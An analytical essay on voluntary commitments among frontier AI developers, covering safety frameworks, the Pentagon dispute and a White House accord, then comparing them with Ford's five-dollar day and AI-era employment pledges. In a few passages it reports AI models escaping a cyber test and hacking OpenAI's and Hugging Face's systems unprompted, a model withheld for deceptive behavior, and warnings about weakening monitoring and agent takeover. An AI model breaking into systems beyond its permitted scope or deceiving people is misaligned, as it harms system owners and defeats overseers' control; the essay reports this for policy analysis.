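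The largest American developers mostly met the Seoul commitments' February 2025 deadline for publishing safety frameworks. xAI published only a draft, which it promised to finalize within three months, but the final version didn't appear until August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Neither company faced a formal penalty.

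Some states have since put part of this promise into law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow its own safety framework. But a developer can weaken its framework without risking a fine if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

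### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first major framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company pledged to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities, except in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe with AI. In 2024 it added a broader exception. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, since it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to act.

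OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards against that danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

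OpenAI's provision deters carelessness less than a trigger strategy would, because a careless developer may not mind if OpenAI becomes less careful too, unless it fears a disaster that would hurt them both. The provision mainly limits how much business OpenAI loses by being more careful than others. It also applies to developers that made no promises.

Suppose two firms with this provision each score 8 out of 10 on safeguards. An outsider then releases an equally capable model that scores 3. Each firm could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the outsider, so the least careful developer would have lowered the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it may not help much once a dangerous ability is freely available. Each company can then argue that it adds little risk by offering the same ability, even if several companies together add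 a lot.

Still, OpenAI's provision is an openly conditional strategy rather than a defection. Rivals know in advance what OpenAI might do, and the requirement to confirm the facts makes OpenAI less likely to respond to a false alarm. The provision also didn't clearly break the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own thresholds.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is harder to classify. The company dropped its firm pledge to pause and said instead that it would delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going.

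The models of pacing discussed earlier partly support this. In those models, the danger depends on the firm furthest ahead, so a firm that is behind achieves nothing by stopping. But if companies are only months apart and keep their best AI systems secret, each can plausibly believe that someone else is ahead, so none of them has to wait.

Anthropic didn't strictly defect, because the pledge was its own and it announced the change. But the new policy fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which based a company's duty to stop on the danger, not on its competitive position. Anthropic also changed the pledge as rapid progress made it more likely that the company would have to act on it. Rivals can't rely on a promise that a company may rewrite just before keeping it becomes hard. In Anthropic's favor, it delayed training that November without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

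### The Pentagon dispute

The same month that Anthropic rewrote its policy, it refused to drop two other limits, which barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million in 2025, and the department now wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose. Amodei kept to Anthropic's position when the department set a deadline of February 27.

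Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a public letter urging their companies to hold to the same limits as Anthropic. They argued that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that another would give in. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and the customer benefits from keeping the companies divided. Altman had also told OpenAI's staff that he shared Anthropic's limits.

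About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies linked to foreign adversaries. That night OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks. Altman said that the agreement respected the same two limits and that OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every company. Within days, he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance.

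Whether OpenAI let Anthropic down depends partly on what the contract allows in practice. OpenAI hadn't promised to turn down the work, so it broke no shared promise. If the limits in its contract are as strong as Anthropic's, it may even have secured terms from the department that Anthropic couldn't. But by signing so quickly, it made Anthropic easier to replace and weakened the bargaining position of any company that wanted firmer terms. A joint refusal might not have worked, because xAI had already accepted the department's terms and an agreement to refuse a customer would have raised antitrust questions.

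Anthropic sued in March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order. The employees' support didn't stop OpenAI from taking the contract, but it probably meant OpenAI had more to lose by appearing less principled than Anthropic.

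The dispute also shows a weakness in the implicit bargain, which depends on officials tolerating firms that accept limits that hurt their business. In this case, officials punished a firm because it kept such a limit. A company that expects to be punished for keeping its promises has less reason to make them, even if it trusts its competitors.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that good practices can spread without an agreement, because companies that adopt them attract better recruits and more customers. Amodei also expects safety techniques to spread once Anthropic publishes them, and thinks detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry. In the essay, Amodei accepts that competition can also create a race to the bottom, and presents the competitive spread of good practices, or "race to the top", as a counterweight.

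The argument is consistent with the earlier safety table, in which a firm gained 1 by breaking the standard. A firm would do better to keep the standard if a good reputation brought in recruits and customers worth more than 1. Once every firm kept the standard, none would have an advantage in hiring, but any firm that dropped it would lose people to the others. In principle, then, a practice could last even after it stopped setting any firm apart, provided recruits and customers noticed when a firm dropped it and cared enough to go elsewhere.

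The spread of safety frameworks is probably the best evidence for Amodei's view. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, just before companies made a shared commitment to the idea at the Seoul summit. But the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not simply copying Anthropic. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is a clearer case of one company following another.

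The Pentagon dispute gives some support too, because Claude's rise in the download charts suggests that many people will reward a company for a stand they can see and understand. But downloading an app takes little effort. A business that depends on a model may care more about whether it works well, and may hardly notice how the model's developer protects the weights. Wang and colleagues found low scores for weight security, which we would expect if companies get little credit for work that no one can see, though the scores could also reflect secrecy.

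Companies can also copy looser promises. Anthropic added an exception in 2024 that applies if rivals are careless, and OpenAI added one in 2025. Google said in its February 2025 framework that it might adopt some measures only if others in the field did too. The companies may have reached the same conclusion independently, since they faced the same problem. Either way, a company that looks to its rivals for guidance may learn when it can safely promise less.

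Amodei also acknowledges a tension in the strategy. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but by staying ahead it speeds up the whole field. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and thinks the record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. This is difficult to test because no one knows how quickly or carefully the other companies would have moved if Anthropic hadn't existed.

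### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed later that month and concerned automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors.

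An accident made these requests more urgent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped a cybersecurity test run with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had told them to attack it. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI also couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. OpenAI's two-week training pause was a response to both problems.

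In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies might have to slow down. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that he was concerned about the advance of automated research and the declining reliability of monitoring. Amodei made a fuller case the same month. He had seen little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about future dangers from the weaker models of the time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he argued, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these problems directly.

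Amodei also worried that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He warned in the essay that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) might be able to take over the entire internet if they behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident. He thought every frontier company should respond as if the incident had been its own.

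Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support because of legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and that step made a slowdown easier to verify but did not require Anthropic to slow down.

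### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

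The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," calls for four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text.

| Layer | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking into systems |
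| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three groups and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord leaves open whether these measures will become law but creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

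Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies making them, and open to public verification. The accord does best at suiting its members, since it involves six companies instead of 16, and all but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, are frontier firms. But it doesn't specify what counts as a "robust" control or set a level of danger at which a company must stop. The outside auditor is an improvement on 2023, but reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public would still have to trust the company to reveal what the auditor found.

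The accord may also have changed less than it seemed to. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Promising to continue them required little of the companies, though the promise could matter later if one of them wanted to cut back. The regular meetings may be more useful. Many successful cartels relied on trade associations to share information and settle disputes, and the AI companies could use their meetings in a similar way, within the limits of antitrust law.

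The companies had little reason to fear a penalty for breaking their promises. Duball found no enforcement mechanism and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misused AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies' promises to consumers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and changing the incentives to race would reduce the danger.

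Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). These reactions suggest that the signatories understood the agreement differently. Amodei was asking for slower development, but the accord covers only controls and audits, so a company could satisfy all four layers while developing AI as fast as it liked.

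### What the companies did next

OpenAI's behavior that week was mixed evidence. Hours before the signing, Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had canceled the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards. Canceling a release is a bigger sacrifice than briefly delaying it, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold the model, since customers wouldn't want a deceptive one.

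On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced several products designed to make AI more capable and independent, including a personal assistant. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems. Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay might protect the company from some pressure for quick profits, though Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

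In October, OpenAI endorsed pacing through both collective action by the companies and government measures to change their incentives. It published detailed proposals on cybersecurity, but said only that its proposals on pacing would come "soon". OpenAI thus supported a shared slowdown in principle, but had not yet said how one would work or what it would give up.

Anthropic went further, starting work with embedded evaluators by November and then announcing its delay in training. But Amodei still considered a general pause impractical and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei's second essay instead proposed laws to limit how quickly AI could improve itself and to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole, along with voluntary first steps by Anthropic.

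The accord was the main joint promise of the autumn for Google, Meta and xAI, and it didn't require them to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause, but each acted on its own and was free to resume when it chose. Neither had promised to wait for its rivals or received such a promise from them.

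## Ford's five-dollar day

Like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known promise to share a company's gains with its workers was a single firm's decision. On January 5, 1914, the Ford Motor Company announced that it would pay at least $5 for an eight-hour day. Its minimum had been about $2.34 for nine hours, so the lowest hourly pay would rise from 26 cents to more than 62 cents. The company expected this to cost $10 million in the first year, about half its forecast profit.

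### The offer and its conditions

A worker who had earned $2.30 a day still earned $2.30 in wages, and the other $2.70 of the $5 was a share of profits that depended on meeting the company's requirements, according to *Ford's Five-Dollar Day* by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, point out that calling the money a profit share left the company free to stop paying it if business turned bad. Ford at first described the plan as an experiment and committed to it for only one year.

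Men over 22 could qualify, as could younger men who were married or supporting relatives. From the autumn of 1914, new workers also had to wait six months to qualify. Company officials told the New York Times that they had left women out because women weren't usually heads of families. The writer Robert Conot later suggested instead that the company had nothing to gain by paying women more, because they already came to work reliably and rarely changed jobs. Women joined the plan in October 1916, according to EBSCO.

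A new Sociological Department decided who qualified for the money. Its 150 inspectors visited every worker's home and could withhold the profit share for heavy drinking, gambling, untidiness or a failure to save. They also checked bank deposits, children's school attendance and divorce filings, according to The Henry Ford. A worker who corrected the problem within 30 days got all the withheld money back. One who took longer got only part, and the company gave the rest to charity.

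Most workers qualified, according to John Lee, who ran Ford's personnel department. He reported that 69 percent did so within the first six months and 90 percent by mid-1916, though these figures apparently left out people still in their first six months. The company's accounts for July 1916, reproduced in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), show that 36,626 of its 49,872 employees, or 73 percent, earned $5 a day or more.

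### What the higher pay bought

Economists call pay above the market rate an efficiency wage when it earns back some or all of its cost. Higher pay might attract better workers, persuade existing ones to stay, raise morale, or make people work harder because they have more to lose if the company fires them. Henry Ford later called the five-dollar day "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made".

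Ford had a labor problem. The company was dividing skilled work into tasks that a newcomer could learn in minutes, and people hated the jobs. In 1913, more than 50,000 workers left a workforce that averaged under 14,000. Most stopped coming to work without formally quitting, and the company eventually removed them from its books. A tenth of the workforce was absent on a typical day. In October 1913, Ford raised wages by 15 percent and stopped foremen from firing people at will. Turnover fell that month but seems to have risen sharply again before the end of the year.

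Raff and Summers collected figures from before and after the five-dollar day:

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 13,623 | 12,115 | 18,028 |
| Workers who left | 50,448 | 6,508 | 2,931 |
| Yearly turnover | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Workers fired | 8,490 | 926 | 27 |
| Profit | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |

Absenteeism fell from 10 percent in October 1913 to 2.5 percent a year later. Raff and Summers also estimated that output per worker was 40 to 70 percent above its earlier trend.

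Ford was clearly paying more than it needed to fill its jobs. A week after the announcement, 12,000 men gathered outside the plant in freezing weather, and the police turned a fire hose on them. So many people moved to Detroit for work that the company eventually refused to hire anyone who had lived there for less than six months. It wasn't looking for better workers either, since its engineers were redesigning the jobs to require less skill.

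The savings from lower turnover were surprisingly small. On any given day, a worker costs the company a wage, *w*, plus the chance that the worker leaves, *q*, multiplied by the cost of training a replacement, *T*:

daily cost = *w* + *qT*

Raff and Summers put *T* at $30, or about a week's pay at the new rate. After allowing for a recession that would have discouraged people from quitting anyway, they found that *q* had fallen by 0.52 percentage points a day. That saved about 16 cents per worker per day, while pay had risen by $2.66, so lower turnover recovered only about 6 percent of the cost of the raise. Even the most favorable monthly figures put the recovery at only 19 percent. The calculation leaves out some costs of turnover, such as the disruption when managers didn't know how many people would turn up, but these would have to be very large to make up the difference.

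Harder work probably mattered more. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers wanted "twice as much work" for twice the wages, so the foremen sped up the assembly lines. Workers who could earn only half as much elsewhere had a strong reason to keep up.

Lee reportedly calculated that the plan raised wages by 105 percent but labor costs by only 35 percent. If so, the extra output recovered about two-thirds of the raise. Faster work could also pay for the rest, because Ford couldn't make enough cars to meet demand. In the year to September 1914, it made 248,307 cars and earned a profit of $30.3 million, or about $122 a car. At that rate, 27,000 extra cars would have covered the remaining third of the $10 million.

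This arithmetic overstates the effect of the raise because it attributes all of the extra output to higher pay. Ford had installed its first moving assembly lines in April 1913 and was still reorganizing the factory, so output per worker would have risen without the raise. No one can separate the two effects cleanly. The new methods may also have made the raise more valuable to Ford, because one absent or uncooperative worker could now hold up many others.

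Raff and Summers concluded that the episode strongly supports efficiency-wage theory, but that Ford was probably also sharing substantial rent with its workers. Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, later put more weight on rent and found the usual efficiency-wage explanations implausible. On this view, Ford shared its profits because workers acting together could have stopped production. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, similarly cites an associate's recollection that Henry Ford planned to beat the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, by paying $5 a day. The union had led a strike at the carmaker Studebaker in 1913. Some historians doubt that it was still much of a threat by January 1914, though Henry Ford couldn't have been sure of that.

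These explanations mostly overlap. If workers would otherwise have slowed or stopped the line, giving them a share of the profits was also a way to protect those profits.

### Could the workers have bought enough cars?

In the popular story, Henry Ford paid his workers well so that they could afford his cars. He encouraged this idea himself, writing in 1926 that a company's own employees "ought to be one's own best customers" (Taylor and Selgin 1999, *By Our Bootstraps*). Taylor (2003), in *Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?*, argues that a belief in workers' buying power was the main motive for the raise.

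Ford may have believed it, but the arithmetic doesn't support it. A Model T cost $550 in 1914, or 110 days' pay at the new rate, and the company made about $122 on each car. The table shows what the company could have earned by selling cars to its own workers, who averaged 13,623 in 1913.

| If every worker bought | Cars a year | Profit for Ford | Share of the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
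| One car every five years | 2,725 | $0.3 million | 3% |
| One car a year | 13,623 | $1.7 million | 17% |
| Six cars a year | 81,738 | $10.0 million | 100% |

Even if every worker had bought a new car each year and the cars had cost nothing to make, the company would have taken in only $7.5 million. It also had no shortage of buyers in 1914, so it could have sold any car a worker bought to somebody else.

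Henry Ford argued more broadly that high wages across the country would make everyone more prosperous, including people who might buy a Ford. But a company that raises wages pays the whole cost, while its workers spend most of the money elsewhere. Taylor and Selgin found this problem described in a 1914 book by the economist Hartley Withers, who thought that every company would benefit if all the others paid more, and so each would wait for the others to begin. AI companies face the same temptation over a shared promise. Taylor and Selgin also doubt that a general raise would have worked, because employers might have responded by hiring fewer people or investing less.

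### Why rivals didn't force the wage down

Ford could afford the raise because it made cars much more cheaply than anyone else. Its competitors still built them largely by hand, and in 1913 the Model T had 96 percent of the market for cars priced at $600 or less. Profits over the previous five years had averaged 118 percent of the company's tangible assets. A frontier AI firm, by contrast, would depend mainly on its premium to pay for a promise.

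The planned $10 million came to about $40 for each car Ford made that year. A competitor that paid ordinary wages would have saved that $40, but it couldn't have undercut Ford if its other costs were more than $40 a car higher. Ford still kept cutting its price, from $600 in 1913 to $550 in 1914 and $360 in August 1916.

Other Detroit carmakers didn't have to match the raise to find workers either. The treasurer of one told a newspaper that Ford could employ only so many men and that the rest would have to accept the prevailing wage elsewhere. The crowds that Ford attracted to the city may have made hiring easier for its competitors. Raff found that wages rose widely in the Detroit industry only when orders for the First World War arrived, and thought the increase had little to do with Ford.

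Inflation eroded the value of Ford's five-dollar wage, which competitors had been unable to bring down. According to the price index Raff and Summers used, $5 in 1920 bought only what $2.35 had bought in 1914, almost exactly the old minimum. Ford paid $6 a day in the 1920s, which at 1921 prices was worth about $3.38 in 1914 money. A promise fixed in dollars can therefore lose much of its value without anyone breaking it.

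Ford's cost lead shrank too. Other carmakers began to pay more as they adopted Ford's methods, and by 1928 carmakers' wages were almost 40 percent higher than those in the rest of manufacturing. General Motors offered a range of cars for different incomes, while Ford relied on one basic model. Roe argues that high wages, a vast new factory and payments to shareholders also left Ford short of cash when a recession began in 1920. By the end of the decade, General Motors had replaced Ford as the leading American carmaker. Ford raised its pay to $7 a day early in the Depression, but cut it as sales collapsed.

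General Motors later shared its profits with workers. After the Second World War, it had about half of the American market and faced little foreign competition, so it could settle strikes on generous terms and pass much of the cost on to customers. Roe describes similar arrangements in steel and other industries with only a few large firms. These arrangements were closer to a bargain among several companies than Ford's raise was, but the companies bargained with unions and didn't have to rely on one another's goodwill. Competition from Europe and Japan later made such generosity harder to afford, much as deregulation did in trucking.

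### What the Dodge brothers sued over

John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of Ford's shares, sued the company in November 1916, almost three years after the raise. They wanted larger dividends and an end to the company's expansion. People sometimes say that shareholders sued because Ford paid its workers too much, but Raff and Summers found no evidence that any minority shareholder had seriously objected to the five-dollar day.

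The company had paid $41 million in special dividends between December 1911 and October 1915 and then stopped. It made nearly $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held almost $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford wanted to spend much of the money on doubling the main plant and building an ironworks on the River Rouge. He also cut the price of each car by $80, which the Michigan Supreme Court calculated would reduce revenue by at least $48 million a year. That was nearly five times the planned cost of the five-dollar day.

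Henry Ford testified that he wanted to employ more people and help them build up their lives. In February 1919 the court said that directors must run a business mainly for its shareholders' profit and can't sacrifice that profit to benefit others. It upheld an order for the company to pay a dividend of about $19.3 million. But it let the company's expansion go ahead, because judges "are not business experts", and it listed wages, working hours and prices among the decisions that belong to directors.

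Roe connects the lawsuit to the wage because both high pay and the new factory used cash that could have gone to shareholders. In Roe's view, Henry Ford had sound commercial reasons for both but couldn't say so, because workers and customers would not have liked to hear that he was buying off a union to protect a monopoly. The court's decision suggests that a company making a costly promise is legally safer presenting it as good business than as a gift.

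### What an AI company could copy

A frontier firm with a large enough lead could make a generous promise, as Ford did, and keep it even if no competitor joined in, but only while its lead lasted. Ford stayed well ahead for about a decade, while the frontier firms are only months ahead of open-weight models.

The promise would also have to bring the firm something in return. Henry Ford had little temptation to drop the five-dollar day in 1914, because he would have risked bringing back the absences and turnover. None of the other Detroit carmakers had promised to pay $5, so we can't learn from this episode whether they would have kept such a promise together.

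Ford's workers got their share partly because the company needed thousands of them to come in every day and keep pace with the assembly line. An AI company may have similar reasons to treat its own researchers well. But it doesn't depend on its customers' workers in this way, so a pledge to protect their jobs wouldn't pay for itself as Ford's promise did.

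## Employment pledges in an economy adopting AI

Henry Ford could promise $5 a day because he employed the workers who would receive it, but the frontier AI firms employ very few of the people whose jobs AI might take. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) put Anthropic's staff at 4,747 that June. Even at OpenAI's planned size, the two companies together would have fewer than one employee for every 10,000 private-sector workers in the United States.

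Managers at the companies that buy AI will make most of the decisions about jobs. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes how they might first stop creating jobs, then stop filling vacancies, and finally replace the workers they still have. Employers that adopt AI could therefore make employment pledges, as could AI companies about their own staff. AI companies could also promise to limit, or charge more for, uses of their models that replace workers.

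### What companies have promised their own workers

In January 2026, executives at Meta, which develops AI and employs tens of thousands of people, began planning Project OT (Organization Transformation), in which AI agents would take over much of the staff's daily work. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters investigation of the plan. Meta considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent, with layoffs in May and November. On the night of May 19, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the November layoffs. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. Reuters couldn't establish what had changed Zuckerberg's mind, but Meta's own data showed that the agents were producing far more code but few additional features.

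In June 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta employees that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, but added, "I don't want to over promise," according to Prokerala's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). This was closer to a six-month forecast than a pledge, and it left room for cuts to particular teams. Meta may also have given up little by saying it. A company that keeps workers because AI can't yet replace them might not keep them once AI can.

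Some employers that use AI have gone further. In 2023 the Indian online broker Zerodha promised not to fire anyone because of AI (Mollman, 2023, *CEO vows not to ‘fire anyone because of A.I.’*). Fortune (2025) contrasts Walmart's plan to maintain its headcount with Salesforce, which had cut 4,000 customer support jobs, and Accenture, which warned that workers it couldn't retrain might have to leave. Walmart could maintain its headcount and still replace some workers with others.

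A promise not to lay anyone off has a different gap, because a company can shrink by not hiring. If a tenth of its workers leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will lose 41 percent of its workforce in five years without any layoffs. Fortune (2025) reports that many companies already give AI as a reason for slower hiring. This may do the most harm to young workers who were never on the payroll and whom the pledge doesn't mention.

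Keeping workers may cost less than many executives expect. *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at billion-dollar companies using AI agents and other automation. Eighty percent of the companies had cut jobs, but those that cut the most had almost the same financial returns as those that cut the least. Because the survey compares different companies, it doesn't show how the same company would have done with fewer cuts. Still, if job cuts often add this little to returns, some employers could keep an employment pledge without giving up much.

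Employers' regret about layoffs won't necessarily help the people who lost their jobs. The research company Forrester found that 55 percent of employers regretted laying off workers for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Forrester expected employers to quietly reverse half of these layoffs, but with jobs that were abroad or paid much less. An employer could then save money from a layoff even if the AI failed.

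### What AI companies could do about their customers' jobs

In January 2026 Amodei suggested that AI companies steer customers away from "cost savings", which he defined as doing the same work with fewer people, and toward "innovation", or doing more with the same number. He thought this might buy society some time but conceded that any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both, according to Fortune (2026).

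This suggestion would be hard to turn into a firm rule. A software company can use the same coding model to finish more projects or to lay off programmers, and the company that sells the model may never learn which. Charging more for uses that replace workers would be hard for the same reason. A customer could also avoid the surcharge by switching to an open-weight model.

AI companies have found it easier to help pay for retraining. In June 2026 a new nonprofit, RAISE US, started with more than $500 million for education and training. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon among the nonprofit's main partners. A recent Senate bill would have paid employers up to $9,000 a person for on-the-job training. At that rate, $500 million would train about 55,000 people. The training could be valuable, but funding it doesn't commit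 any partner to keep jobs, and Amazon had eliminated 14,000 the year before.

Retraining also depends on how well it is run. Amodei and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, both supported government-funded retraining and some protection for workers' wages. Dimon mentioned the American program for workers who lost jobs to trade after the North American Free Trade Agreement, but admitted that its benefits had been too hard to get, according to Fortune (2026).

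### Why employers may automate too much

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that layoffs like these could hurt employers too, because workers are also customers. A company that replaces a worker keeps the entire saving but shares the loss of that worker's spending with its rivals.

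Suppose *n* identical companies sell in the same market. A worker costs $1 and AI can do the job for 30 cents, so automating the job saves 70 cents. The worker recovers 30 cents of the lost dollar through a new job or government benefits and is 70 cents poorer. If workers spend half their income in this market, the companies together lose 35 cents of sales. The company that automated the job loses only 35/*n* cents of those sales.

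Some jobs are harder to automate than others. In the model, the extra cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to a friction of *k* for the hardest. If *s* is the saving per job and ℓ is the spending lost, a company that considers only its own profit automates jobs until it reaches the share

(*s* − ℓ/*n*)/*k*

If the companies chose a common rate to maximize their joint profit, they would count all the lost spending and stop at

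(*s* − ℓ)/*k*

With *s* at 0.70, ℓ at 0.35 and *k* at 1, the joint rate is 35 percent. The table compares this with the outcome when the companies compete, showing profits and workers' income as percentages of the original wage bill. Workers' income includes what laid-off workers earn or receive elsewhere.

| | Jobs automated | Profit gained from automation | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint choice | 35% | 6.1% | 76% |
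| Two companies compete | 52.5% | 4.6% | 63% |
| Four companies compete | 61% | 2.7% | 57% |
| Very many companies compete | 70% | 0% | 51% |

With very many companies, competition removes half of workers' income and leaves the owners no better off than if nobody had automated. Each company still does best by automating, whatever the others do, so knowing about the problem doesn't solve it.

Better AI can make the problem worse. If AI also lets a company produce more, each company has another reason to automate, because it expects to take sales from its rivals. When all of them automate, these gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the rate of automation under competition rises, while the rate that would maximize the companies' joint profit stays the same.

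### Could employers agree to hold back?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement among the companies would enforce itself. That is right if the companies choose only once, as in the model. But employers make these choices repeatedly, so they could use a trigger strategy, in which each keeps to the joint rate until another breaks the agreement.

As before, *C*, *D* and *N* are a company's yearly profits under the agreement, when it alone defects and after a collapse. Let *g* be the gap between the competitive rate and the joint rate, which is ℓ(1 − 1/*n*)/*k*. Measured against the original wage bill, a defector's gain in the first year is

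*D* − *C* = *kg*²/2

After the agreement collapses, each company earns less than it did under the agreement, by

*C* − *N* = *kg*²/2

These amounts are equal because both profit curves have the same shape. While its rivals hold back, a company's own profit peaks at the competitive rate. When all the companies move together, their profit peaks at the joint rate. A company therefore gains as much by moving up a distance *g* to the competitive rate alone as it loses when all the companies make the same move. With two companies, each amount is 1.5 percent of the wage bill.

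Since *D* − *N* is the sum of the two amounts, the required discount factor is

(*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*) = 1/2

The patience needed to sustain the agreement doesn't depend on the number of companies, whereas in a price-fixing cartel ten firms need much more patience than two. Under this agreement, a larger group gives each company more to gain by defecting, but it raises the loss from a collapse by the same proportion. The required discount factor of one half corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent, so almost any solvent company would be patient enough. With a yearly discount factor of 0.8, the agreement would survive even if the others took three years to notice a breach, but not if they took four.

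The result holds as long as both rates lie strictly between zero and 100 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a case with no friction, in which each layoff destroys more spending than it saves. Together the companies would choose to automate nothing, but each company on its own automates everything. If AI costs 70 cents instead of 30, the required discount factor is 0.71 for two companies and approaches 0.86 as their number grows, so reasonably patient companies could keep this agreement too.

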